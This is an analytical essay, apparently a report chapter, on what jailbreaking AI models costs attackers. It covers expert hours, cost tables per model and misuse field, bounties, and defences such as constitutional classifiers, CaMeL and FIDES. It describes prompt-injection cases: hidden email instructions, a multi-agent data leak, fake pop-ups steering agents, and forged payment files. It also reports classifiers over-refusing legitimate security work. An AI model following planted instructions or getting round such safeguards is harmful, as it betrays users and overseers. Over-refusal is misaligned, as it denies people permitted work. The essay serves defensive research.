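Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities once the safeguards made it too difficult, but nobody outside the company knows what it had spent by then. Records of real attacks seldom include the attacker's costs. Testers can record their hours and spending, so controlled tests are the best source of figures on the time and money needed to develop an attack.

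### Why a success rate is not a cost

Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers within a fixed number of tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that complies immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. If the test allows ten tries, the attack success rate is 100 percent for both models, although the second took ten times as much effort to break. If the test allows only nine, the rate for the second model is 0 percent, even though one more try would have broken it.

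The success rate also counts all tries equally, whether the tester pasted in a sentence from a forum or ran a long search on expensive hardware. It can change a great deal with the form of the test. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 models. In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from 18 to 73 percent against Gemini 3 Pro and from 3 to 25 percent against GPT-5.4, but fell by 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. An attack with a high success rate also may not work consistently from one run to the next (Xu, Hu and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026), and a criminal would have to pay for the failed runs.

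A forecaster needs to know what resources the attacker used to succeed. Expert hours are the natural unit when someone has to invent the jailbreak. The number of queries matters when the provider limits or watches each account's traffic, and the number of accounts matters when the provider closes them and the attacker has to replace them. A tester who knows the prices can convert all three into money. Most tests measure only one of these four quantities.

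### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models in cooperation with their developers. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Xander Davies, who leads the team, measures how hard a jailbreak is to find by how long the team needs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) called this "a pretty rough metric" and gave three comparisons.

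| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Type of request, on the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Provider, among the latest models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours partly because the testers broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the later model. The 10 minutes don't include the work of discovering the public attack.

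More capable models were not much harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers for particular kinds of misuse. The developer's spending on safeguards, and the subjects that spending covers, are therefore more useful than capability for predicting how hard the next model will be to break.

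The newest jailbreak times are similar to the longest from 2025. In spring 2026, the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking help from the latest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also gives six hours for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The security firm Penligent reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about, and the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI considers its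 later GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguards may have kept improving between 2025 and 2026, even though the expert time needed to break them went from seven hours to six. The seven hours were for biology safeguards and the six for hacking safeguards, and the testers had another year to refine their methods. Davies says his team's attacks have become more sophisticated whenever the defences have. The UK AI Security Institute has since developed an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems, which could reduce the expert hours further.

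### The same attacks on four models

Timm, Struppek and their colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models in July 2026 by running the same attacks on each. They collected 67 common jailbreak techniques and combined them in 1,500 ways, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced tester. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

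Random combination produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the tester's choices produced 385 and 231, respectively. Neither approach produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

About 6 percent of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77 percent of the tester's. For Gemini, the figures were 2 percent and 46 percent. An experienced attacker would therefore have needed to try far fewer combinations, though acquiring that skill took the tester years of practice.

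Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding one universal jailbreak roughly as

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The cost estimates assume an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining combinations on about a hundred requests. The estimates also adjust for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer ways to break a safeguard than ten different tricks.

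| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

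FAR.AI's headline figures are lower, at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, because FAR.AI divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts hacking help from Grok at $24 on that measure. An attacker who skipped the quick check on eight requests would spend $719 to $954 on Grok. The dollar amounts depend heavily on assumptions about how the attacker works, but the ranking of the models stays the same. FAR.AI also cautions that its figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

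Biology was the exception for the two weaker models. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5, which was no better protected than Grok 4.3 in the other fields. This matches the UK institute's finding that developers defend biology much more carefully than most other subjects.

Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, objected that jailbreaks differ in severity. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant, but they did not check whether the instructions were accurate or would have helped anyone do harm. They think the gap between the models is too wide for this to change the ranking, and they are probably right. The objection matters more for predicting attacks than for ranking models, because an attacker has little reason to pay $300 for a jailbreak if a search engine gives the same answer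 for free.

A result of "over $14,200" means none of the combinations worked. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. The estimate also applies only to attackers who try combinations at random. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because these would have been too expensive to run at that scale.

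An expert who learns from each refusal may do it for less. At $200 an hour, the six hours the institute's experts spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the two results are compatible, since OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute's test and the institute's experts were not combining known techniques at random. Still, "over $14,200" is clearly not the minimum for every attacker.

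Breaking a safeguard for a single request is easier still. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one family of attacks, which revised a request after each refusal, succeeded 477 times against Fable 5. More than half of those successes (247) came at the first step, and later revisions added fewer and fewer. The most effective attack on the newer Fable 5.1 did not revise requests. Someone who needs only one answer may therefore get it with little effort from a model with no known universal jailbreak.

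### Counting the attacker's computing

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose a measure that would put very different attacks on one scale. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of the target model, any second model that helps write the requests, and the model that judges the answers. Running a model takes roughly

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where the parameters are the learned numbers in the weights. They then plot the share of requests that the attack has broken against the average computing spent per request. Their main summary figure is the amount of computing at which half of the requests have been broken. This is close to what cryptographers call a work factor, the effort needed to break a code.

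The tests used three kinds of attack on ten small open-weight models. The table shows how many trillions of operations each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests.

| Model | Ready-made templates | Rewriting by a second model | Search using the target's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 39 | 400 |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of training on example answers | 52 | never reached half | never reached half |
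| Tulu 3, after all its training | 26 | 72 | 504 |

With the method that needed the most computing, the larger Qwen model took 20 times as much to break as the smaller one, but with templates it took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose the method, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. By that measure, the later stages of Tulu 3's training halved the computing needed to break it.

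Training aimed specifically at safety also had mixed effects. After it, a version of Qwen3 took somewhat more computing to break with templates but much less to break by searching its weights. With templates, the safety-trained model took about five times as much computing to break on harassment as on hacking. An average over all subjects would hide the lower figure for hacking, the subject criminals are most likely to want help with.

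This measure is better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. The most expensive attack took up to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or up to three minutes per request. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, that is at most 5 cents per request. The measure leaves out the attacker's own time, which would cost far more, and the effort behind a jailbreak that someone else has published. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which uses a similar measure, points out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a list would count as zero operations. The measure is therefore least informative about public tricks and simple pretexts, which criminals mostly rely on.

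### What better classifiers cost the provider

Classifiers account for much of the extra time that testers now need. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-known example. They are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and block.

Anthropic's researchers published the first version in January 2025. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, most of them presumably from honest customers. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

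The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, came out in January 2026 and avoids most of this extra computing by running a light check on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a more thorough classifier. It needed a fortieth of the computing of a simpler classifier that examined every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system. The defence now takes much less computing to run but is still hard to break, and a provider can use the computing it saves to protect more subjects.

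OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol. A classifier monitors the model's internal activity, and if it detects a likely problem, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. This lets the model itself refuse less. OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers on biology prompts chosen to be difficult. It wrongly refused 1.1 percent of harmless requests, down from 8.3 percent for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe answers to 5.7 percent of the most dangerous ones, up from 4.2 percent.

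With Fable 5, Anthropic instead widened the classifiers' safety margin. Its classifiers for hacking block a large fraction of the requests it considers low-risk, such as looking for software flaws that other tools can already find. They can also block debugging by mistake. A security engineer who meets these refusals every day may switch to another provider, so the refusals can lose Anthropic revenue as well as goodwill.

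### What testers don't have to pay

Test results can overstate or understate what a criminal would pay. Testers often work with the developer, who may explain how the safeguards work or give them accounts that stay open after hundreds of forbidden requests. A criminal has to guess how the safeguards work, buy new accounts when old ones are closed, and risk prison.

The difference is largest for long tasks. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single request, because serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the attacker's cost rises exponentially. Whether it does depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a task takes 50 exchanges and each attempt to get past the safeguards works nine times in ten. An attacker who can retry after each refusal will need about 56 attempts. If the provider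 closes the account at the first refusal and the attacker has to start over, the chance of completing all 50 exchanges is 0.9^50, or about half a percent, and the attacker will need around 194 accounts on average. Testers with protected accounts can keep retrying, so their results can leave out most of a criminal's costs.

Other differences make breaking a safeguard cheaper for criminals than for testers. A tester looking for a universal jailbreak has to prove that it works on most requests, while a fraudster can stop at the first useful answer. Criminals can also wait for someone else to publish a method. Motive could raise or lower a criminal's costs relative to a tester's. A criminal expecting $75,000 may keep going after a salaried tester would give up. But a tester may also spend a week on a model that a criminal would quickly abandon for an easier one.

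### Bounties as prices

Some developers pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, and these bounties are the nearest thing to a public price for a jailbreak. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against biological misuse. In 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5.

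If somebody claims a $25,000 bounty, finding the jailbreak probably cost them less than that, or at least they expected it to. They may also have wanted the recognition, in which case they would have accepted a smaller reward. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because the jailbreak may be too expensive to find, or too few qualified people may have been invited or interested.

Contests make the cost of an attack harder to estimate because most participants earn nothing. Anthropic invited the public to attack its constitutional classifiers in February 2025. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, four of them got through every level, and one found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of all participants' work. At $200 an hour, the same work would have cost $740,000. A criminal would need to pay only for the winner's hours,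 but couldn't know beforehand whom to hire.

A bounty can also raise the price of jailbreaks on the black market. Someone who can legally earn $25,000 from a discovery has little reason to sell it to a criminal for $5,000. This works only for jailbreaks that qualify for the bounty, and only while the developer is willing to buy them.

A larger reward doesn't necessarily mean that a jailbreak is harder to find. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published with the Fable 5 programme, assigns each jailbreak a level from 0 to 4 based on the sum of its scores for four criteria, including discoverability. A jailbreak that anyone could find gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero. If a developer based its rewards on such a scale, it would pay more for jailbreaks that were easier to find, all else being equal. That would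 make sense for reducing harm, but the rewards would be a misleading guide to attackers' costs.

### How a universal jailbreak gets cheaper, and dearer again

Someone who has found a universal jailbreak can spread its cost over every use. If D is the cost of finding it, n the number of uses before the provider blocks it, A the price of an account and k the number of uses an account survives, then

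cost per use = D/n + A/k

Suppose an attacker pays an expert $1,200 for six hours' work on a jailbreak, then uses it 100 times a day through stolen accounts that cost $7 each.

| Time until the provider blocks the jailbreak | Uses | Cost per use if accounts last 50 uses | Cost per use if accounts last 5 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6,000 | $0.34 | $1.60 |
| 10 days | 1,000 | $1.34 | $2.60 |
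| 1 day | 100 | $12.14 | $13.40 |

The first use costs more than $1,200, but the average cost per use falls to 34 cents after 60 days. A fraudster who earns $1 per use makes a profit in only one of the six cases. If each account lasts 50 uses, the fraudster breaks even only if the jailbreak works for 14 days. If each account lasts five uses, the fraudster never breaks even, because the accounts alone cost $1.40 per use.

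Using the jailbreak faster helps only if the provider doesn't notice it sooner. If the provider always catches it after about 1,000 uses, the attacker pays $1.34 per use whether those uses take ten days or one. In that case, the attacker may do better to save the jailbreak for a more valuable target or a more capable model.

What the provider blocks matters as much as how soon it acts. Suppose it catches the jailbreak after ten days but blocks only the exact wording, and the expert can adapt the trick in an hour for $200. The next 1,000 uses then cost 34 cents each, the same as if the original had lasted 60 days. To raise the cost back to $1.34, the provider has to block the underlying trick, so that the attacker needs another six hours of expert work to find a new one.

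## Guaranteed defences against defences that raise the price

Testers estimate how much time and money a jailbreak takes from the attacks they try, so a provider can block every attack they find and still be vulnerable to an easy one they missed. Some researchers therefore work on guaranteed defences, which come with a proof that they block every attack in a defined class if certain assumptions hold. Cost-raising defences have no such proof, and attackers can beat them, but doing so takes more time or money or carries a greater risk of detection.

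### A guarantee for pictures

An attacker can often fool an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, by changing a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) provides one of the clearest guarantees in machine learning, a proof of how large a change one defence can withstand.

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and has an ordinary classifier label them all. The most common label is the answer. An attacker's slight alteration to the picture is much smaller than the noise, so it barely changes how the noisy copies look. It can change only a limited share of the labels, so the most common label stays the same if its lead is big enough.

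The size of alteration that the answer is sure to survive, called the radius, is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the winning label's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ at 0.5, a vote of 90 percent to 10 gives a radius of 0.64, and a vote of 99 to 1 gives 1.16. On the usual 255-step scale, an attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change ten pixels by 80 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

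The proof holds however the classifier works and however the attacker finds the alteration. The computer estimates the vote shares from a sample, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender can reduce as far as they like by taking more samples. The larger drawback is that the classifier becomes less accurate. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

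| Radius | Pictures labelled correctly, with a guarantee | Unaltered pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise protects against larger alterations but also hides details that the classifier needs.

Text has no good equivalent of either the noise or the radius. Language models read text as tokens from a fixed list, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that the usual kind of noise is not well defined for tokens. A defender can alter random characters instead, but the number of altered characters is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning with three letters, while translating it changes nearly every letter and keeps the meaning. Jailbreakers also don't need to stay close to an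 original request, and the extortionist who posed as a security tester wrote a different one.

SmoothLLM, the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, alters random characters in copies of a request and combines the responses. The certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper assumes instead that the jailbreak fails with at least a given probability, which it estimates from two known kinds of attack. A new kind of attack may behave differently, and a false pretext in plain English would probably still work with a few characters altered. For models that accept both pictures and text, the guarantee in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers only the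 picture.

### One email, step by step

Researchers have made more progress on indirect prompt injection, because they can prove things about the system around the model without proving anything about the model itself. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two language models. A privileged model plans the task and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but cannot take any action.

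In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL's design using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
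2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted. The privileged model never sees it.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels the address untrusted as well, because it came from an untrusted email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

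Suppose the email also contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no forwarding step, and the quarantined model, the only one that reads the instructions, cannot add one. The hidden text might still get that model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original proposal had no protection against this, which is why CaMeL labels the data and checks the recipient.

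### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL aims for control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining the agent's actions to a plan that depends only on the user's instructions and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can affect which planned branch the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. The policies limit which data may go where.

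This guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are honest, suitable policies are in place, and the interpreter tracks the labels correctly. It also depends on users paying attention when they are asked to approve an unfamiliar recipient. The CaMeL paper warns that people who get too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always track labels correctly. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is below $10,000. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is at least $10,000. But CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the program changes it, so the unchanged variable counts as public and the program can email it to anyone. CaMeL's design is strong, but there is no mathematical proof that the software implements it.

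Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove a theorem about every program written in it. Roughly, changing the untrusted data cannot change the probabilities of what the trusted part of the system does, except by stopping the program from finishing. The theorem depends on developers labelling each source of data correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. It also allows an exception called endorsement, in which a program deliberately treats a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Some tasks, such as paying a bill that arrives as a file, are impossible without endorsement.

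In tests on simulated banking tasks, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the details in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request, which the agent paid while following its plan exactly. Tracking where data came from cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when both arrive in the same way, so the only certain protection is to refuse all such payments.

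### How much work still gets done

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and attacks that try to disrupt them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with adapted code in which all 629 attacks failed, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30 percent) when nobody was attacking. SecureClaw's own design, which lets the agent choose its next step as it goes, completed 59 tasks.

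Garby and colleagues found a similar loss on the banking tasks. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5 percent) with its policies on and about twice as many with them off. Their own agent did roughly as well as CaMeL did with its policies off, partly because it could use endorsement.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how separating the models, without any policies, affects performance on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models write better plans, so the loss may keep shrinking, but it probably won't disappear, because most failures came from having to plan before seeing any data. If an email says that the meeting has moved and that Bob's assistant now handles the calendar, a person would change the plan, but CaMeL can do so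 only if the privileged model's plan already covered this possibility.

CaMeL's benefit also depends on the model. In tests without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would make it less useful without preventing any successful attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these attacks did not adapt to the model, and that in a large contest where attacks did adapt, some succeeded against every leading model tested.

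### Newer designs and first deployments

A guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An attacker had planted instructions in the applicant database. The coordinating agent included the database text in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. It stopped every attack in their tests, but reduced the success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

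*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent does anything. For example, if a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a mathematical model of every path the plan could take, searches for a path that breaks the rule, and sends any it finds back to the privileged model so that it can repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the search manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

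Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the privileged model writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear. The average plan contains 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and about half of it is alternatives the agent doesn't need. This design kept up to 57 percent of the leading models' performance. It is still vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan includes closing cookie pop-ups, an advertiser can display a fake pop-up that leads to a malicious site when the agent clicks on it. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the agent has followed its plan.

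Microsoft has begun to offer developers similar protection. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. In one example, an agent reads a bug report that contains hidden instructions to open a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The agent can open the file, but FIDES then labels everything in the session private and blocks the comment. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version for GitHub's command-line programming assistant, and adds that labels can also stop accidental leaks, such as an agent revealing one colleague's confidential sales figures in a reply to another.

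Microsoft calls both versions experimental. FIDES treats a tool's output as trusted and public unless a developer labels it, so one forgotten label can undo the protection.

### Why harm is harder to define

CaMeL's interpreter can record where data came from without analysing what the data means. A proof that a model never helps with a harmful request would need an exact definition of harm, and harm depends on what people mean and what they do afterwards. A penetration tester and an extortionist can send the same request. The Russian-speaking malware developer asked for components with legitimate uses, and the dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an honest role-play app. A list of forbidden answers would miss these cases, and a definition broad enough to cover them would also forbid much of what honest customers want.

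Even an exact definition might not be enough. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Attackers can easily write prompts that get harmful answers but look the same as innocent ones to any such filter. The paper also describes a natural setting in which checking the model's answers would take an impractical amount of computing. A developer therefore cannot assume that a separate filter will make every model safe. The proof shows that such models exist, but not how often filters fail on the models people use or how much work an attacker has to do to get past them.

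A developer can prove narrower statements, for example that an agent has no way to send email. These guarantees limit what a jailbroken model can do, but they don't help when the answer itself is forbidden.

### Raising the price in layers

A provider can make misuse unprofitable without proof that its defences will hold. Classifiers, monitoring and quick patching make each use of a jailbreak more expensive, while bans, identity checks and rate limits make accounts more expensive. No single measure has to stop every attacker, as long as the total cost exceeds what the attacker expects to gain.

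Google uses several imperfect defences to protect Workspace, its office software, from indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Suppose an email contains hidden instructions to leak a document through a web link. Classifiers may detect the instructions, and Google has trained its Gemini model to ignore commands it finds in data. If the model obeys anyway, other software may remove the link or block the combination of tools the attack needs, or the user may have to confirm the action.

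Google looks for new attacks through its own testers, automated tools, bounties for outside researchers and public reports. When it finds one, it can block the attack by changing a setting in its existing software, for example to remove a particular pattern of text. It then generates many variants of the attack and retrains its classifiers and the model on them, which is meant to stop attackers from succeeding by simply rewording the instructions.

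Some of these layers follow fixed rules, as CaMeL does, but Google offers no proof that the layers together block every attack of a given kind. Gavish reports that training Gemini has reduced the success rate of attacks without making the model less efficient at ordinary work. He gives no figures, so outsiders can't estimate how much more an attack now costs.

### The case for proofs

Defences without proofs have repeatedly passed their developers' own tests, then failed against researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence. Cohen and colleagues note that if such a defence survives a test, we learn only that one particular attack failed.

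Willison argues that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is a "failing grade" in security, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent. This is right when attempts are almost free. Someone who sends 10,000 malicious emails past such a filter gets about 100 through. But if the provider closes the attacker's $7 account after every failed attempt, an attacker with a 1 percent chance of success will spend about $700 on accounts before succeeding. Whether 99 percent is good enough depends on how much a failed attempt costs and how much a success is worth.

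AI also makes attacks cheaper. A jailbreak that takes an expert six hours today may cost a few dollars with an automated tool next year, so a provider has to keep improving its defences to keep the price of an attack the same. Cheaper AI helps providers too, and constitutional classifiers have become cheaper to run, but providers can't be sure of keeping up. Cheaper computing does not weaken a correct proof of control-flow integrity, although it may help attackers find mistakes in the software or the proof's assumptions.

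### The case for raising costs

A proof covers only the attack routes that its authors considered. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) describes a proof that information in seL4, the core of an operating system, could flow only where the security policy allowed. Five years later, the Spectre attack violated that property by exploiting the processor, which the proof had not covered. Similarly, an attacker who can't get an instruction past CaMeL can still steal the user's password.

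A guaranteed defence also has a definite cost but an uncertain benefit. Imagine a company whose agent attempts 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $5 if it succeeds. If the defence lowered the agent's success rate by 13.4 percentage points, the company would lose $670 a month, even if nobody attacked. The defence would be worth buying if, for example, it removed a 1 percent monthly chance of losing more than $67,000. An agent that can move large sums would easily meet this condition, but one that summarises newsletters would not.

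The people who recommend a defence may never find out that it was unnecessary. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that no observation can prove a system secure, although a successful attack can prove it insecure. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim that such a password is unsafe, because a break-in may still come. Because nobody can refute claims that a measure is necessary, security advice tends to accumulate, with no good way to rank it or remove what is useless.

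Herley's argument counts against the claim that every agent needs CaMeL, but not against proofs that a defence is sufficient. One successful attack can show that a claim of sufficiency, or one of its assumptions, is false, as the attack on the team of CaMeL agents did. The argument also applies to a provider who says that a new classifier has "improved security", because if attacks don't fall, the provider can always say that they would otherwise have risen. Herley's remedy is to state in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. For instance, a provider could predict that identity checks will double the price of resold accounts within three months, and then check the advertised prices.

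### Two routes to the same prize

Suppose a company holds something worth $10,000 to a thief. One way to steal it costs $1,000 and another costs $3,000, and both always work. The table compares this thief, who wants the money, with an attacker who values the same thing at $1 million.

| Defence | Gain for the thief | Gain for the other attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,000 | $999,000 |
| A perfect defence of the $1,000 route | $7,000 | $997,000 |
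| Both routes raised to $12,000 | −$2,000 (no attack) | $988,000 |
| A perfect defence of both routes | No attack | No attack |

A perfect defence of the cheap route adds only $2,000 to the thief's costs, because the thief switches to the other route. The company would have got the same result by raising the price of the cheap route to just over $3,000. Raising the price of both routes to $12,000 deters the thief without any proof that either route is secure, but it barely affects an attacker who values the prize at $1 million. Only a perfect defence of both routes stops that attacker, provided there is no third route.

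The result also depends on how long attacks stay expensive. Suppose AI can do all the work on either route, and the price of AI falls 13-fold in a year, the average rate that Roodman and Bye estimated. A $12,000 attack would then cost about $920, and the thief would make over $9,000. The company would have to raise the price of an attack again, whereas a perfect defence of both routes would still work. If the company could guarantee the defence of only one route, it would need to keep raising the price of attacking the other.

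### Which defence fits which attack

Guaranteed defences are best suited to indirect prompt injection, especially in agents that can spend money or read secrets and whose tasks are predictable enough to plan in advance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises assuming that planted instructions will eventually get past the model and limiting what the model can do. For a general assistant that must react to whatever arrives in an inbox, CaMeL currently reduces usefulness too much, so layered defences like Google's are more practical. The same product can use both, with a strict plan for payments and lighter protection for summaries.

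Nobody can prove that a model will never help with harm, so providers have to rely on making jailbreaks take more time and money. This should work well against fraudsters, who have cheaper alternatives and whose gains are limited. It works less well when a single answer could be extremely valuable to the attacker. A provider can then restrict the relevant capability to verified customers or leave it out of the product.

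Access resale is the easiest attack to make unprofitable. Resellers of free credit may earn only a few dollars per account, so identity checks, spending limits and faster account closures can remove their entire profit. Blocking payments hurt spammers in a similar way. Even if a defence were proven to prevent all login theft, resellers could still open fake accounts or share real ones.

Illicit distillation uses the same kind of answers that honest customers buy, so the only guaranteed defence is not to sell those answers. OWASP recommends limiting how many requests each customer can make, but a developer with millions of dollars can spread its requests over thousands of accounts. Hiding the model's reasoning is more promising because it makes every answer less useful for copying the model, however many accounts the developer has.

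To prevent weight theft, a developer needs strict limits on as many routes as possible, because the weights may be worth far more to a state than the developer could make it spend to steal them. For example, if the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the servers can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder needs at least 200 days to copy them over the network. This holds only if the intruder can't compress the weights or raise the limit. The developer also needs separate controls to stop an employee from copying the weights onto a disk.

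## Attackers who do not want money

Forecasts based on profit should be least accurate for attackers who do not want money. The rule for when an attack is worth making still applies to them if fun, intelligence or revenge counts as a gain, but these have no market price. Interviews and case reports are the best evidence of what such attackers want and how much effort they will make to get it.

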